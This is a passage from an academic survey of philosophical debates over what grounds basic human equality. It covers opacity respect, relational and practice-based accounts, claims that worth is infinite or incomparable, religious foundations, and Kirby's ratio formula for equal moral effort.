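Carter answers that an appeal to being human either favours our own species without good reason or includes too much. He and Wollner agree that opacity respect conflicts with compensating people for deficits in basic capacities, but they disagree about which to give up. Carter keeps opacity respect because he has not found a convincing alternative basis for equality. That is a reasonable ground for keeping it for now, but it will not persuade anyone who is more certain that disabled people should get help than that equality needs such a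 basis.

The conflict may be narrower than it looks. Testing someone's eyesight need not involve judging their basic capacities for agency, because poor eyesight does not make anyone less of a person. A state can help people who reason slowly without identifying them, by writing its forms in plain language and offering everyone free advice. A doctor who tests a man's failing memory at his request does not seem to disrespect him. The difficult cases involve scarce and expensive help, such as a personal assistant for someone with a serious intellectual disability. An official has to decide who needs the assistant most, which requires comparing people's abilities.

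In those cases, it matters what the official does with the comparison. Giving Ann an assistant because she finds planning difficult does not treat her as less important than Ben. The official uses her score to find out what she needs, whereas under weighted voting, her score gave her less say. Carter could accept this distinction and forbid only the use of scores to set people's standing. But he would then have to weaken his argument that inspection in itself damages outward dignity, and that argument explained why standing should not follow the scores.

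### Children

Children pose a different difficulty. Floris points out that they have a right to nurture, protection and education, which adults cannot provide while keeping the distance that opacity respect demands. A teacher has to know which of her pupils can follow an argument and which need more help. She would wrong them if she refused to look beyond their outward conduct.

Floris concludes that opacity respect may explain why competent adults are equals but cannot explain why children are. Children's equality would need to rest on some other attitude that fits them. This position is coherent, but it doesn't explain why a child and an adult are equals, since each attitude would establish equality only within its own group.

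The difficulty also arises with some adults. A man in the early stages of dementia may still meet the minimum, but his family would be neglecting him if they did not watch how well he was managing. They can do this and still let him make his own decisions for as long as he can. They seem to owe him both respect for his choices and close attention to his abilities.

### Floris's three conditions

Floris thinks that Carter's theory has the right structure even if opacity respect is the wrong attitude. He argues that any property that gives a being moral status calls for an appropriate way of valuing the being that has it, such as respect, love, care or concern. A defender of the threshold has to find an attitude of this kind that also explains why differences above the minimum do not matter. Indifference would not do, for example, because nobody owes it to people as persons. Floris sets three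 conditions:

- The attitude must be *fitting*, meaning that it is an appropriate response to the property that gives the being its status. Praise is a fitting response to someone commendable, and blame is not.
- It must be *basic*, meaning important enough among the things people owe one another to support a firm commitment to equality.
- It must be *independent*, meaning that it does not already presuppose that people are equals.

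The case of children suggests that opacity respect is not always fitting. Wollner's objection suggests that it is not basic, because a duty to help people seems to take priority over it. Floris does not try to settle the dispute between Wollner and Carter.

His example of an attitude that fails the third condition comes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who distinguished two kinds of respect. *Appraisal respect* is esteem for someone's conduct or character. *Recognition respect* for persons means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person. A judge may have no esteem for a swindler but still owe him a fair hearing. Darwall holds that recognition respect for persons, unlike appraisal respect, does not come in degrees.

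Even if everyone has a claim to recognition respect, a kind of respect that has no degrees, solving the problem of basic equality requires explaining why it has none. According to Floris, Darwall's answer is that giving people different degrees of it would be incompatible with treating them as equals. This answer assumes that people are equals, so recognition respect can describe how to treat people we already consider equals but cannot justify considering them equals.

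In later work, Darwall bases people's equal dignity on their competence to make demands on one another and to answer for what they do. Husi asks why people with more of this competence should not have more dignity. Defining recognition respect as equal does not answer him, because he can deny that anyone has a claim to respect defined that way.

### Whether any attitude meets all three

Floris does not name an attitude that meets all three conditions, though he says that finding one is the only viable way to defend a threshold. That seems too strong, since Andersson defends a threshold without relying on any special attitude. But Andersson's defence is limited to distributive justice, so such an attitude might still be necessary for morality as a whole.

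Love is one candidate on Floris's list. Most parents think it would be wrong to love a clever child more than a slow one, and they do not base this belief on a theory of equal worth. But few people believe that they owe love to every stranger, so love is hard to defend as basic.

Concern for people's well-being is more promising in that respect. It applies to any being whose life can go well or badly, and few moral ideas are more basic. But concern comes in degrees, so a sceptic can accept that Ann and Ben both have a claim to it and add that Ben has a claim to more. Requiring *equal* concern would rule this out only by assuming equality from the start.

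Opacity respect, as Carter defends it, does better on independence because he starts from the dignity of agents and the practice of holding them responsible. Bennett's version lacks this advantage because he assumes that it is valuable for people to relate to one another as equals, and asks what such relationships require.

It is less clear whether opacity respect is fitting, even for adults. People usually respond to a valuable ability by noticing how much of it someone has, as an audience does with a pianist. Carter has to say that agency calls for a different response. Medical consent gives him some support. A surgeon has to check that a patient who refuses an operation understands what she is refusing. Once he is satisfied that she does, he must accept her decision and give it as much weight as the same decision from a cleverer patient. Here it does seem fitting to check whether someone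 has enough of a capacity without measuring how much more she has.

The example supports equal authority better than equal worth, as does Parr and Slavny's interest in running one's own life. Carter can still say that the surgeon must not use scores to decide whether Ann or Ben gets the last bed, but respect for their choices does not explain why.

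## The case that equality comes from how people treat one another

Rawls, Sher and Carter each start with something that people have and try to show that it makes them equals. Other philosophers start with how people treat one another. In an unfinished paper published after his death, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen observed that someone may regard others as equals because he wants to treat them that way. The usual view is that he treats them as equals because he believes they are, and Cohen thought this view sent philosophers on a "wild-goose chase" for the features that make people equal. For example, he said, if he and his wife treat each other as equals, they do so because of the kind of relationship they want, not because of some feature they have noticed in each other.

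The idea is older than Cohen. In the 1940s the philosopher Margaret Macdonald argued that someone who says all people are of equal worth is taking a side rather than stating a fact. A few years later Hannah Arendt wrote that people become equal as members of a group that decides to guarantee its members equal rights, rather than being equal from birth. Waldron calls such views "decisionistic". Their weakness is that a group could just as easily decide to rank its members, so recent writers have tried to explain what makes equality the right decision.

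### Sangiovanni on treating people as inferiors

In *Humanity without Dignity* (2017), the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni rejects attempts to base equality on human dignity and starts from what is wrong with treating people as inferiors. He distinguishes *basic moral status* from *equal moral status*. A being has basic moral status if it has a conscious point of view from which things matter to it. Such a being matters for its own sake, and people must be able to justify what they do to it. A being with equal moral status also has a claim to be treated as an equal.

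Hierarchy alone does not violate equal moral status. A conductor, for example, directs an orchestra without wronging the players. Even using someone can be harmless. In his *Editor's Introduction* to a symposium on Sangiovanni's book, Maffettone (2018) mentions its example of glancing at a stranger's watch to learn the time. Sangiovanni is interested in more serious cases, in which people dehumanise or infantilise others, treat them as objects or mere tools, or stigmatise them.

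Sangiovanni argues that these forms of treatment violate equality when they involve *social cruelty*, which is wrongfully exploiting another person's vulnerability to attack or destroy her capacity to develop and maintain an "integral sense of self". Ordinary cruelty causes severe suffering but need not attack this capacity. He contrasts a broken arm with rape, which attacks the victim's sense of self as well as her body.

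Galeotti (2018) explains in *How We Are Morally Equal* that an integral sense of self includes being able to form and revise an image of who one wants to be, and to present oneself to others. This sense of self depends partly on other people's recognition. Sangiovanni thinks the capacity for it is valuable because it is part of all the most important human goods. For example, a career or a friendship means little to someone who can no longer see it as her own.

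His derivation of equal status runs roughly as follows:

1. Treating people as inferiors is wrong when it is socially cruel.
2. Social cruelty is wrong because it attacks their capacity for an integral sense of self.
3. This capacity is so important to people that everyone else has a duty not to attack it.
4. So everyone who is vulnerable to such attacks has a right against them.
5. To have this right is to have equal moral status.

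Sangiovanni also asks for opacity respect, but as a way to protect people from social cruelty. He accepts that people differ in how vulnerable they are and concludes that others' duties towards them differ too. If ridicule would crush Ann but only annoy Ben, people may have to be more careful with Ann. Her greater claim to protection does not give her greater worth, because Sangiovanni never compares how much people are worth.

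Sagar (2017), in *Back to basics*, doubts that this answers the variations objection. He asks why the fact that all people are vulnerable makes them equals if they are vulnerable to different degrees. He suspects that the argument rests mostly on the duty of opacity respect, and that Sangiovanni has not explained where that duty comes from.

The content of the right gives Sangiovanni a partial answer. Sceptics can accept a universal right not to be tortured without accepting equality. It is harder for them to accept a universal right not to be treated as an inferior, because a society that ranked people by worth and acted on the ranking would often violate it. If a hospital announced that Ben would get the last bed because people like Ann counted for less, it would stigmatise her. But if the hospital applied the rule in secret, and Ann died believing that the beds had run out, it would still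 have treated her as worth less than Ben, though it would be hard to say that it had attacked her sense of self.

Maffettone reports a related objection from Ariel Zylberman. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus was a slave, but his master Epaphroditos let him develop as a philosopher, which was central to his sense of self. The two were plainly not equals, yet Epaphroditos does not seem to have been socially cruel. Sangiovanni could reply that being owned undermines the conditions for a secure sense of self, since Epaphroditos could have withdrawn his permission at any time. That is plausible, but it greatly broadens the idea of social cruelty. If every relationship that gives one person such power over another counts as socially cruel, then social cruelty explains little about why the relationship is unequal.

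### Floris's objections

Floris (2020), in *Two concerns about the rejection of social cruelty*, also suspects that Sangiovanni's account misses some wrongs that violate equality. His other concern is that the account has disturbing implications for how beings with only basic moral status relate to one another.

Floris had developed a more detailed criticism the year before. Suppose that five people will die unless Jack breaks either John's arm or the wing of John's canary. Jack apologises to John and has no wish to demean him, so breaking his arm would not be socially cruel. Floris argues that if the injuries are otherwise alike, Sangiovanni's view implies that Jack should toss a coin. Most people would say that Jack should injure the bird.

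One reply is that the injury would be worse for John, who can reflect on what Jack has done to him. Floris answers that this explanation relies on John's mental capacities, so it still starts from a property. But Sangiovanni can consistently say that capacities make some injuries worse while denying that they give anyone higher worth. If John and the canary had the same amount to lose, Sangiovanni would have to accept the coin toss. That result will trouble people who believe that humans rank above animals, but not those who give equal weight to equal interests in any species.

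Floris's other argument is about rights. Thomas runs a large company and sends his assistant, Susan, abusive and demeaning emails. Sangiovanni can say that Thomas is attacking something of great value to her. Floris objects that this doesn't show that Thomas owes it *to Susan* to stop. He borrows an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. If the duty to obey the Ten Commandments is owed to God, someone who breaks one by harming his neighbour wrongs God, not the neighbour. For Thomas to wrong Susan, she must matter for her own sake, and Floris thinks only some property of hers could explain why she does. So Sangiovanni must either base equality on a property or give up the claim that people have equal rights.

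Sangiovanni's idea of basic moral status helps him here. Susan matters for her own sake because she has a point of view, so Thomas wrongs her when he demeans her. This makes the theory less radical than it first appears, since it uses a property to explain why Susan matters and a kind of wrong to explain why she is an equal. Sangiovanni therefore also faces Kirby's question to Sher about why everyone with a point of view should matter to the same degree.

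### Phillips on refusing to give reasons

The political theorist Anne Phillips, in *Unconditional Equals* (2021), thinks the search for a justification of equality has itself done harm. Modern European thinkers proclaimed that all men were equal while excluding women, the poor and colonised peoples. Phillips argues that these exclusions were no accident. If people are equals because they are rational, anyone who wants to deny a group equality has only to question its rationality. Some groups were said to be inferior by nature and others not yet ready for equality. Her view differs from the popular account, in which these thinkers had the right principle but applied it inconsistently, and later generations extended it to everyone.

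Phillips (2024) argues in *When equality needs no justification* that contemporary theories remain too close to this pattern. She told Pearson in *Equality has Always Been Conditional on Being a Particular Kind of Human* that even a seemingly innocent reason, such as "Like me, they have dignity", sets a condition that someone might fail to meet.

Phillips's alternative, in *Unconditional Equals*, is to treat equality as "a commitment and a claim". People create equality by committing themselves to regard others as equals and by claiming it when others treat them as inferiors. They need not like everyone or approve of what everyone does, but they must not treat anyone as beneath consideration. Phillips also disputes the common belief that nearly everyone already accepts basic equality, citing class snobbery. She argues that people's status as equals depends partly on reducing material inequality.

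The history shows that people who wanted to exclude others found conditions useful, but not that the conditions caused the exclusion. Slaveholders profited from slavery and might have found another excuse if nobody had mentioned reason. Reformers have used the same conditions to include people, as Mary Wollstonecraft did when she argued that women were as capable of reason as men. In *Constructing Moral Equality*, the philosopher Suzy Killmister (2022) shares many of Phillips's worries but thinks the trouble comes from appealing to inherent properties, not from giving any reasons for equality.

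Refusing to give reasons is also a defence that anyone can use, including an aristocrat committed to rank. Phillips can answer that commitments to rank have terrible results and hers does not. This is a good answer, but it is a reason for equality. It imposes no condition on individuals because it concerns what happens when a society sets conditions, not what any particular person is like.

### Sagar on how the belief arose

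Sagar complained in 2017 that Sangiovanni's theory lacked a history of where ideas of equality came from. Sagar's own book, *Basic Equality* (2024), supplies one. He argues that belief in basic equality results from the practice of treating others as equals, and he uses psychology and history to explain how that practice developed.

As Gilabert explains, the psychological part begins with *essentialism*, a tendency to divide the world into sharply distinct kinds. Someone who thinks this way about tigers will assume that a tiger without stripes is still a tiger underneath. The same tendency has helped people portray other groups as lesser kinds of human, and so justify slavery and genocide. But it can also lead people to believe that all humans share one essence.

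Psychology cannot explain why the second belief spread when it did, since people have presumably been essentialists for much longer than most of them have been egalitarians. Sagar therefore turns to history, mainly Western history. Christians had long taught that God loved all humans and made them in his image. A secular version of this idea became dominant only after the Second World War, when liberal democracies wanted to distinguish themselves from fascism and communism. Movements for workers, women and colonised peoples also contributed.

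A belief with this history could still be false, and Sagar thinks the belief in a human essence is false. He calls it a "double fiction" because people act as if there were a human essence and as if it alone settled questions of fundamental worth. He still recommends keeping the fiction, because societies immersed in it have less cruelty and injustice. He also thinks people can keep living by it after learning that it is a fiction, because they can see how they benefit from it.

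Sagar and Phillips consider much the same history, but Sagar thinks the idea of a shared human nature has protected people, while Phillips thinks it has given others an excuse to exclude them. Both could be right about different periods. But Phillips's examples show that a society can talk about human equality and still be very cruel, so Sagar's case depends on people applying the fiction to everyone. The effects of the belief are also hard to separate from those of wealth, courts and elections, which spread in many of the same countries.

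### Who is included

Even if no property makes people equals, a defender of equality has to say which beings are included. Sangiovanni's answer leaves out some humans, because he admits that beings without self-consciousness lack the rights that make up equal moral status, though they still have basic moral status. Etinson (2019), in *On 'aristocratic' dignity*, points out that equal status is supposed to protect people from being dehumanised and stigmatised, and asks whether Sangiovanni means that others may treat mentally incapacitated people in these ways. He also observes that Sangiovanni relies on a capacity that humans do not share equally, after criticising theories of dignity for doing the same.

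Galeotti proposes a repair based on how people respond to humiliation. They become indignant without first testing the victim's sense of self. They presume that she has one, so it can serve as a range property. When the victim plainly lacks a sense of self, as someone with advanced dementia may, the indignation is often stronger. Galeotti infers that such a person has moral status and fundamental rights, which protect her from degrading treatment. On this view, she still lacks *equal* status because she cannot have rights that require agency, such as the right to sign a contract.

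Phillips and Killmister count every human as an equal. Phillips says that people have equal standing simply because they are human. She denies that we would have to treat great apes or AI systems as equals if they turned out to have some valued human ability. She thinks humans owe animals a great deal, but for other reasons. A critic will say that being human is also a property, so Phillips has set a condition of her own.

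Killmister gives a more developed answer, which distinguishes the biological species from *human* as a social kind, a category that people create and maintain through their norms. Voters are another social kind, since the law decides who belongs and gives every member the same vote. She argues that societies have likewise created a status that comes with equal worth and rights, and have given it to every member of the species. As evidence she cites human rights institutions and the Memphis sanitation workers who went on strike in 1968 with signs reading "I am a man". The signs would have made little sense if being human did not already carry a claim to equality.

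On this view, species membership determines who counts as an equal but does not explain anyone's worth. Similarly, a child's address may determine which school she attends, but nobody thinks it makes her more deserving. Waldron asks what features of the individuals would make sense of drawing the boundary there. Killmister replies that the reasons can include the effects of drawing it elsewhere, and that dividing humans into equals and unequals would almost certainly end in tragedy. She compares humans' special duties to one another with those between relatives. People may do more for their parents than for strangers without believing their parents are superior.

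This is a good reason to include infants and people with profound disabilities, whom capacity theories do not easily cover. But it applies only to exclusions that would have bad effects, and a society might exclude a very small group without endangering anyone else. Killmister could say that the harm to that group is tragedy enough, but she would then be relying on the claim that its members' suffering matters as much as anyone's.

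In a talk in July 2026, Killmister said that her earlier account was at least partly wrong. She is now exploring whether some of the processes by which people construct the human give everyone formal equality while other processes simultaneously make some people inferior. If so, existing practice supports inequality as well as equality, and someone has to explain why the egalitarian part should prevail.

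### Whether an unequal society is mistaken

Critics of practice-based views ask what defenders of these views could say to a society that ranks its members by birth, if almost everyone in it approves. Sagar describes a real opponent of equality, the early twentieth-century moral philosopher Hastings Rashdall, who thought that defending the "higher" races might require sacrificing countless members of other races. Sangiovanni does not try to convince someone like Rashdall, who accepts other moral values but denies equality. Killmister likewise addresses people who already believe in equality.

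Arguments for people who already believe in equality can be worth having, since those people may want to know whether their belief survives reflection. Gilabert thinks Sagar's version concedes too much. Sagar writes that if people collectively stop viewing and treating one another as basic equals, "then we will stop being basic equals". Gilabert finds this strange, because most believers in equality think people would still be equals but would be mistaken about it.

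He also objects that Sagar makes moral truth depend on people's own values. If one group's deepest values support equality and another's support rank, then it is true both that people are equals and that they are not, which is a contradiction. Sagar could avoid the contradiction by saying that each claim is true only for the group that holds it. But then the two groups do not really disagree, whereas an egalitarian who condemns a caste system thinks its defenders are wrong.

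Killmister faces a milder form of the problem. She concedes that people can take away what they confer, but she compares equality to money, which is hard to abolish because so many institutions depend on it. This makes equality more secure, but it does not show that a society that never established equality has made a mistake.

Sangiovanni has more to say to the ranked society, even if he does not expect to convert it. Humiliation can damage people's sense of themselves whether or not their neighbours approve of it, and people at the bottom of a hierarchy often resent their position even when the official doctrine is that they should not. Sagar can similarly object that such a society is cruel. Rogers (2026) argues that objections to the evils of denying equality are only contingent, because they apply to hierarchies that have bad effects and leave open whether a benign hierarchy would be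 acceptable. Rogers also finds the commitment to equality too vague, because its defenders do not specify what it requires of them.

The example of Epictetus shows what a benign hierarchy might look like. If those at the bottom were safe, content and respected in their own roles, a theory based on cruelty would give little reason to object to it. Rogers proposes basing equality on the badness of social alienation instead. That may cover more cases, but Rogers would need to show that every hierarchy of worth alienates someone.

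### Whether equal relations need equal worth

Waldron challenges this whole approach by claiming that relational equality needs basic equality as a foundation. Members of a group can treat one another as equals and still hold outsiders in contempt. Spartan citizens called themselves *homoioi*, often translated as "equals", and lived off the labour of the helots, whom they held in bondage. Cohen's marriage example has a similar limit. He and his wife chose each other and the kind of relationship they wanted, but most citizens never choose one another, and some would prefer to be masters. A relational egalitarian has to explain why the helots were entitled to equal relations with people who did not want such relations.

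*What Relational Egalitarians Should (Not) Believe* weakens one possible link between the two ideals. Some relational egalitarians hold that people relate as equals only if they both treat and regard one another as equals. The paper argues that they should give up the second requirement. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes similarly observed that nobody can argue with a neighbour without assuming for the moment that the neighbour is as wise as he is, even if he doesn't believe it. So people could perhaps have equal relations without believing in equal worth. But Waldron's claim can also be about why people *ought* to have such relations, and showing that they can have them without the belief does not settle that question.

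Sangiovanni can say that treating people as inferiors is wrong because it does them grave harm, a reason that does not mention equal worth. This would have been a strong argument against the treatment of the helots. But it runs into difficulty when someone has to choose whom to protect. Suppose Ann and Ben would suffer equally from the same humiliation, and an official can prevent it for only one of them. If Ben's suffering mattered more because he had more worth, the official should always protect Ben. Sangiovanni can reject that conclusion only by holding that the same harm counts equally whoever suffers it, which is already a claim of equal worth.

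## The case that human worth is not a quantity

The sceptic's claim that more capacity brings more worth makes sense only if people can have more or less worth. Immanuel Kant thought they cannot, because persons have a dignity that nobody can price or exchange. Many religious thinkers trace human worth to God rather than to abilities that vary from person to person. Spiegelberg suggested, in a passage that later philosophers mostly overlooked, that people are equals in moral effort because anyone can make full use of whatever ability they have.

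### Price and dignity

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while something with a dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. Someone who loses an ordinary watch can buy another just as good, but parents whose child dies do not recover what they lost by having another child.

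This contrast rules out certain trade-offs. If Ann's worth were equivalent to five million dollars, a company that killed her to make six million would gain more value than it destroyed. Walden (2023), in *Great Beyond All Comparison*, imagines a film villain who is ready to kill schoolchildren for three hundred dollars. He would be just as mistaken if he demanded a thousand dollars a child, because his mistake was to set a price at all. Kant's view also explains why a surgeon may not kill Ann for her organs to save Ben and one other patient. If worth came in amounts, two people would presumably have more of it than one, and the surgeon could claim to have saved more worth than he destroyed.

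But a ban on exchanging one person for another does not show that people are equals. If Ann's and Ben's worth cannot be compared, as may be true of their various strengths, then her worth is neither greater than his, nor less, nor equal.

A small improvement can show whether two things are equal or incomparable in value. If two bags of rice weigh the same, adding a spoonful to one makes it heavier than the other. But someone who cannot rank a career in medicine against a career in music will probably still be unable to if the medical salary rises by a hundred dollars, so the two careers were not exactly equal in value. If Ann's and Ben's worth is incomparable in this way, no improvement in Ben's reasoning will put him above her, but the two are not equal in worth either.

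If people's worth cannot be compared, a noble is wrong to claim that he is worth more than a serf, but the serf is also wrong to claim that he is worth as much as the noble. Incomparability also gives a hospital little guidance about who should get its last bed. If two patients have equal claims, a lottery seems fair because it favours neither. If their claims cannot be compared, the hospital might still hold a lottery, but an official might also think she is free to pick, as people do between careers. A defender of equality needs a further principle to stop her from always picking people like Ben.

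### Infinite value and irreplaceable value

In *The Uniqueness of Persons*, Zagzebski (2001) finds two ideas in Kant's account of dignity. A person has *infinite value*, which is greater than the value of any number of things with a price, and *irreplaceable value*, which means that no other person could make up for her loss. Kant seems to have thought that these go together, but Zagzebski gives examples of each without the other. A world with life may be infinitely better than one without it, even though similar organisms could replace every living thing with no loss of value. An original painting may be irreplaceable without having infinite value, since it may not even be very good.

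Infinite value and irreplaceable value have opposite implications for equality. Zagzebski points out that infinite value can be compared, since it is higher than any finite value and, on her definition, equal to other infinite values. If Ann and Ben both have infinite value, they are equals. Irreplaceable value, as she understands it, allows no comparison. She concludes that a person can have both kinds of value, but only because of different features.

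Assigning each person infinite value would make everyone equal in worth, but it would also make saving five people no better than saving one, because adding infinite values of the same size produces no more than one of them alone. One per cent of an infinite value is still infinite, so a government that multiplied values by probabilities would have to treat a slight danger to one person as seriously as certain death.

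This arithmetic does not apply to irreplaceable value, but such value needs an unusual basis. Other people could share any quality that Ann has, such as rationality or kindness, so Zagzebski argues that no quality can make her irreplaceable. She proposes that each person has an "incommunicable" subjectivity, a way of being that nobody else could have even in principle. On this view, when Ann tastes chocolate, her experience is *Ann's tasting chocolate*, and Ben cannot have that experience, however similar his own may be. When she dies, the experiences that only she could have are lost. Zagzebski admits that she has "no idea how this position can be defended."

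Being unique is not enough for dignity, since a spider might also be unique in this way. Zagzebski therefore adds that persons have infinite value because of qualities in their nature, and she finds it plausible that rationality, self-consciousness or the ability to act for another's sake has such value. In a footnote she allows that high value would also be enough if combined with irreplaceability.

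A sceptic can use that concession, because the qualities on her list come in degrees. If they give people a high but finite value, Ben could have more of it than Ann, just as one of two irreplaceable paintings can be better than the other. Zagzebski can answer that persons, unlike other things, cannot be compared, and she finds the word "equality" misleading because it suggests that everyone has the same position on some scale. But with that answer, her theory replaces the claim that people are equals instead of defending it.

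### Why a capacity with degrees should give a worth without them

The argument that worth should vary with the capacity it is based on applies only to moral properties that come in degrees, so someone who says that dignity has no degrees escapes it on a technicality. The sceptic can still ask why a capacity that Ann and Ben have in different amounts should give them a worth that does not come in degrees.

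David Velleman answers that valuing a person properly involves refusing to compare her with others. For example, a mother who began to weigh up which of her children she would rather lose would seem to have misunderstood what it is to love them. Velleman thinks this refusal can be the right response to a value that everyone shares, so Ann does not have to be unique to deserve it. Zagzebski finds this psychologically implausible because she thinks people would treat someone as irreplaceable only if they believed she was. Velleman also faces the objection that Husi and others raised against Carter, which is that a duty not to compare people does not show that they would be equal if compared.

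Walden defends the stronger claim that comparing the worth of persons is impossible. His argument relies on two principles:

- Every person is worth at least as much as every possible thing, where a "thing" is something that has value only because of its relation to persons, as a muffin does because someone enjoys it.
- There is no limit to how valuable a possible thing could be. A medicine that cures one disease could cure two, for example, and more people could benefit from it.

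If a person had finite worth, the second principle would imply that a thing could be worth more, which the first principle forbids. So a person's worth is infinite.

Walden sees that infinite worth would not make people incomparable, let alone equal. In the nineteenth century the mathematician Georg Cantor showed that infinite collections come in different sizes. The smallest infinite size, that of the whole numbers, is ℵ₀ (aleph-null), and the next is ℵ₁. An aristocrat could accept that everyone has infinite worth and still claim that ordinary people have ℵ₀ of it and natural aristocrats ℵ₁.

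To block this move, Walden extends the second principle to infinite values. He imagines a people who value answers to mathematical puzzles, and value an answer more when it describes a larger collection. Since no size of collection is the largest, there is no limit, finite or infinite, to how much they could value something. By the same reasoning as before, a person's worth lies beyond all of Cantor's sizes, so nobody can use those sizes to rank people.

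The weakest part of the argument is the first principle. Walden supports it by saying that a thing cannot be worth more than whatever gives it its value. This claim is plausible, but if a cup of tea is precious only because Ben treasures it, the claim shows that Ben is worth at least as much as the tea, not that Ann is. To conclude that every person outranks every possible thing, Walden needs to assume that Ann's worth is no lower than that of the people who give those things their value, and a sceptic would dispute that assumption.

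Walden acknowledges that incomparability also creates a practical problem. Suppose someone must disappoint either one friend or a dozen others. If settling the conflict between these duties requires comparing the value of the people on each side, it cannot be settled. He suggests that the fitting response to a person's worth is closer to the awe people feel before a mountain than to applying a rule. This may describe how it feels to recognise another person's importance, but it does not help a doctor with one bed decide which of two patients should get it.

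### Worth that comes from God

The religious answer traces human worth to something other than ability. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, says that a person's worth rests on having been created in the image of God, not on particular skills, cognitive achievements or success. It warns against valuing people for the work they can perform. On this view, an unborn child or an unconscious patient has full dignity.

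On this view, the sceptic is wrong to assume that the basis of human worth comes in degrees. Ben reasons better than Ann, but he is no more God's creation than she is. However, the Vatican's note also describes intelligence as an essential aspect of how humans are made in God's image. Likeness comes in degrees, so perhaps a better reasoner resembles God more closely. The note addresses part of this worry by treating rationality as belonging to human nature "whether exercised well or poorly", and by using the word broadly enough to cover loving, choosing and desiring. Ann's worth then depends on the kind of being she is, and that kind matters because God created it.

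Waldron relies on religion in a different way. He thinks, according to Commonweal's review of *One Another's Equals*, that people are equals if their capacities fall within a common range, and that they don't need a transcendent feature that everyone has in precisely the same way. His theory needs to explain why that range is so important, and he suggests that the explanation may have to be religious. According to The New York Review of Books, he thinks reason, autonomy, moral agency and love take on a deeper significance within a story of free will, sin, repentance, forgiveness and salvation.

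A story of this kind could explain why differences within the range do not matter. A villager who reasons slowly and a brilliant theologian can both do wrong, repent and be forgiven. Cleverness may help the theologian describe salvation, but it does not bring him closer to it. The story does less to explain the worth of people who are too severely disabled to sin or repent. Pope John Paul II warned against basing human worth on capacities that the most vulnerable people lack, and said that people owe one another equal care because God entrusts them to one another.

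The religious ground also covers people who do terrible things. A review in the New York Review of Books describes an Israeli Supreme Court decision on the targeted killing of Palestinians, in which Aharon Barak wrote of unlawful combatants that "God created them as well in his image." Waldron admires this passage as an example of equality applied in a hard case. The reviewer suggests that a sceptic might see it as dignifying inhumanity, since the court then adopted a broader account of who counted as taking part in terrorism.

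Even a believer has to explain why God values people *equally*. Being created by God does not establish it, since most believers think God created the other animals too. If God values Ann and Ben equally because of something about them, the sceptic will ask what it is and whether they have it in equal amounts. If God simply chooses to value them equally, the view resembles Macdonald's idea that believing in equality means taking a side, though here God takes the side. A believer may find this satisfactory, since God's love could give people worth rather than respond to worth they already had. But believers have also held that God appointed kings and nobles to rule over others, so the doctrine of creation supports equality only with some further teaching about how God regards people. Waldron, in *Human dignity and our relation to God*, accepts that religious accounts of human equality "are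 seldom articulated clearly".

### What the religious argument offers a non-believer

Some religious writers think that people can recognise human dignity without sharing their faith. Franklin (2024), in *Dignitas infinita and the Worth of Persons*, quotes a Vatican declaration that everyone's infinite dignity is "fully recognizable even by reason alone". If so, an atheist can know that people have this dignity even if its full explanation involves God. But an atheist who takes this view is, much like Arneson, confident that people are equals but unable to say why.

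Waldron's suggestion that equality might need a religious foundation is more of a challenge. He first made it in his 2002 book on John Locke, *God, Locke and Equality*. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that he has to show that people cannot reach an adequate idea of basic equality without appealing to God. The failure of secular theories so far is some evidence for this, but another may yet succeed. And even if Waldron did show that equality requires God, a convinced atheist could just as reasonably give up equality as become religious.

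Readers without faith can still learn from the structure of Waldron's argument. In the story of sin and forgiveness, people's capacities matter because they let people take part in it, and greater capacity does not give anyone a better role. Secular thinkers can also say that people have lives to answer for, in which they choose, do wrong and make amends. They would have to show that this is as important as believers take salvation to be.

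### Equal moral effort

In the Gospel of Mark, a poor widow puts two small coins into the temple treasury, and Jesus says that she has given more than the rich, because they gave what they could spare and she gave all she had. Spiegelberg applied a similar idea to moral effort in general. He argued that the moral value of an effort depends on the share of their energy and ability that people use in trying to find and achieve the right goal, not on how much they have. Someone with little ability can therefore earn as much of this value as anyone else.

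Kirby, who thinks that basing equality on merely having a capacity only relocates the variations objection, sees a more promising strategy in this passage. He compares people to boxes that hold between one and a hundred cubic metres. The boxes have different volumes, but anyone can fill any of them to 10, 50 or 100 per cent. He then distinguishes *ethical value*, which is the good that someone actually achieves, from *moral value*, which depends on how that achievement compares with what the person could have done:

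*m* = *e*/*r*

Here *e* is the ethical value someone achieves, *r* is the most they could achieve, and *m* is the moral value of what they do. If Ann could achieve at most 10 units of good and Ben at most 100, the formula gives these results:

| Person | Most they could achieve, *r* | What they achieve, *e* | Moral value, *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Ben | 100 | 80 | 0.8 |
| Ben, making less effort | 100 | 30 | 0.3 |

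In the last row, Ben does almost four times as much good as Ann, but his action has less moral value. Since *m* varies with what people do, the formula does not imply that everyone is equally good. But everyone has the same ability to reach any value of *m* from 0 to 1, which Kirby calls equal relative potential.

Kirby accepts that people differ in capacity and that those with more ability can achieve more good, as the pressure of reason would lead one to expect. But a larger *r* also raises the standard by which their achievements are judged, and the two effects cancel out.

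### Objections to the effort argument

People's potential is exactly equal only if everyone has a continuous range of options. Suppose Ann can do only three things, which would achieve 0, 5 or 10 units of good. Her possible scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, so she can't score 0.8. Ben could, because he has many more options. Kirby notes that both could still reach the highest and lowest scores. That may be the equality that matters most, since anyone can do their best.

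Harm is harder to fit into the formula. Kirby allows that *e* might include negative values. If wrongdoing also counts in proportion to what a person could have done, a dictator who could kill a million people and murders one has used a millionth of his power to harm, while a man who could kill only one person, and does, has used all of his. The dictator's murder would then be far less bad than the other man's, which is absurd. A defender could apply the formula only to good actions, but would then have to explain why power raises the standard for doing good but does not excuse harm.

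The formula also assumes that people could have acted differently. If determinism is true, everything people do follows from earlier causes, so in a strict sense nobody could have achieved anything other than what they did. In that sense *r* always equals *e*, and everyone who achieves any good scores 1. Compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if determinism is true, usually give "could" a weaker meaning. For example, "Ann could have done more" might mean that she would have done more if she had chosen to. Kirby accepts that the argument needs a theory of responsibility that can survive the objections to compatibilism.

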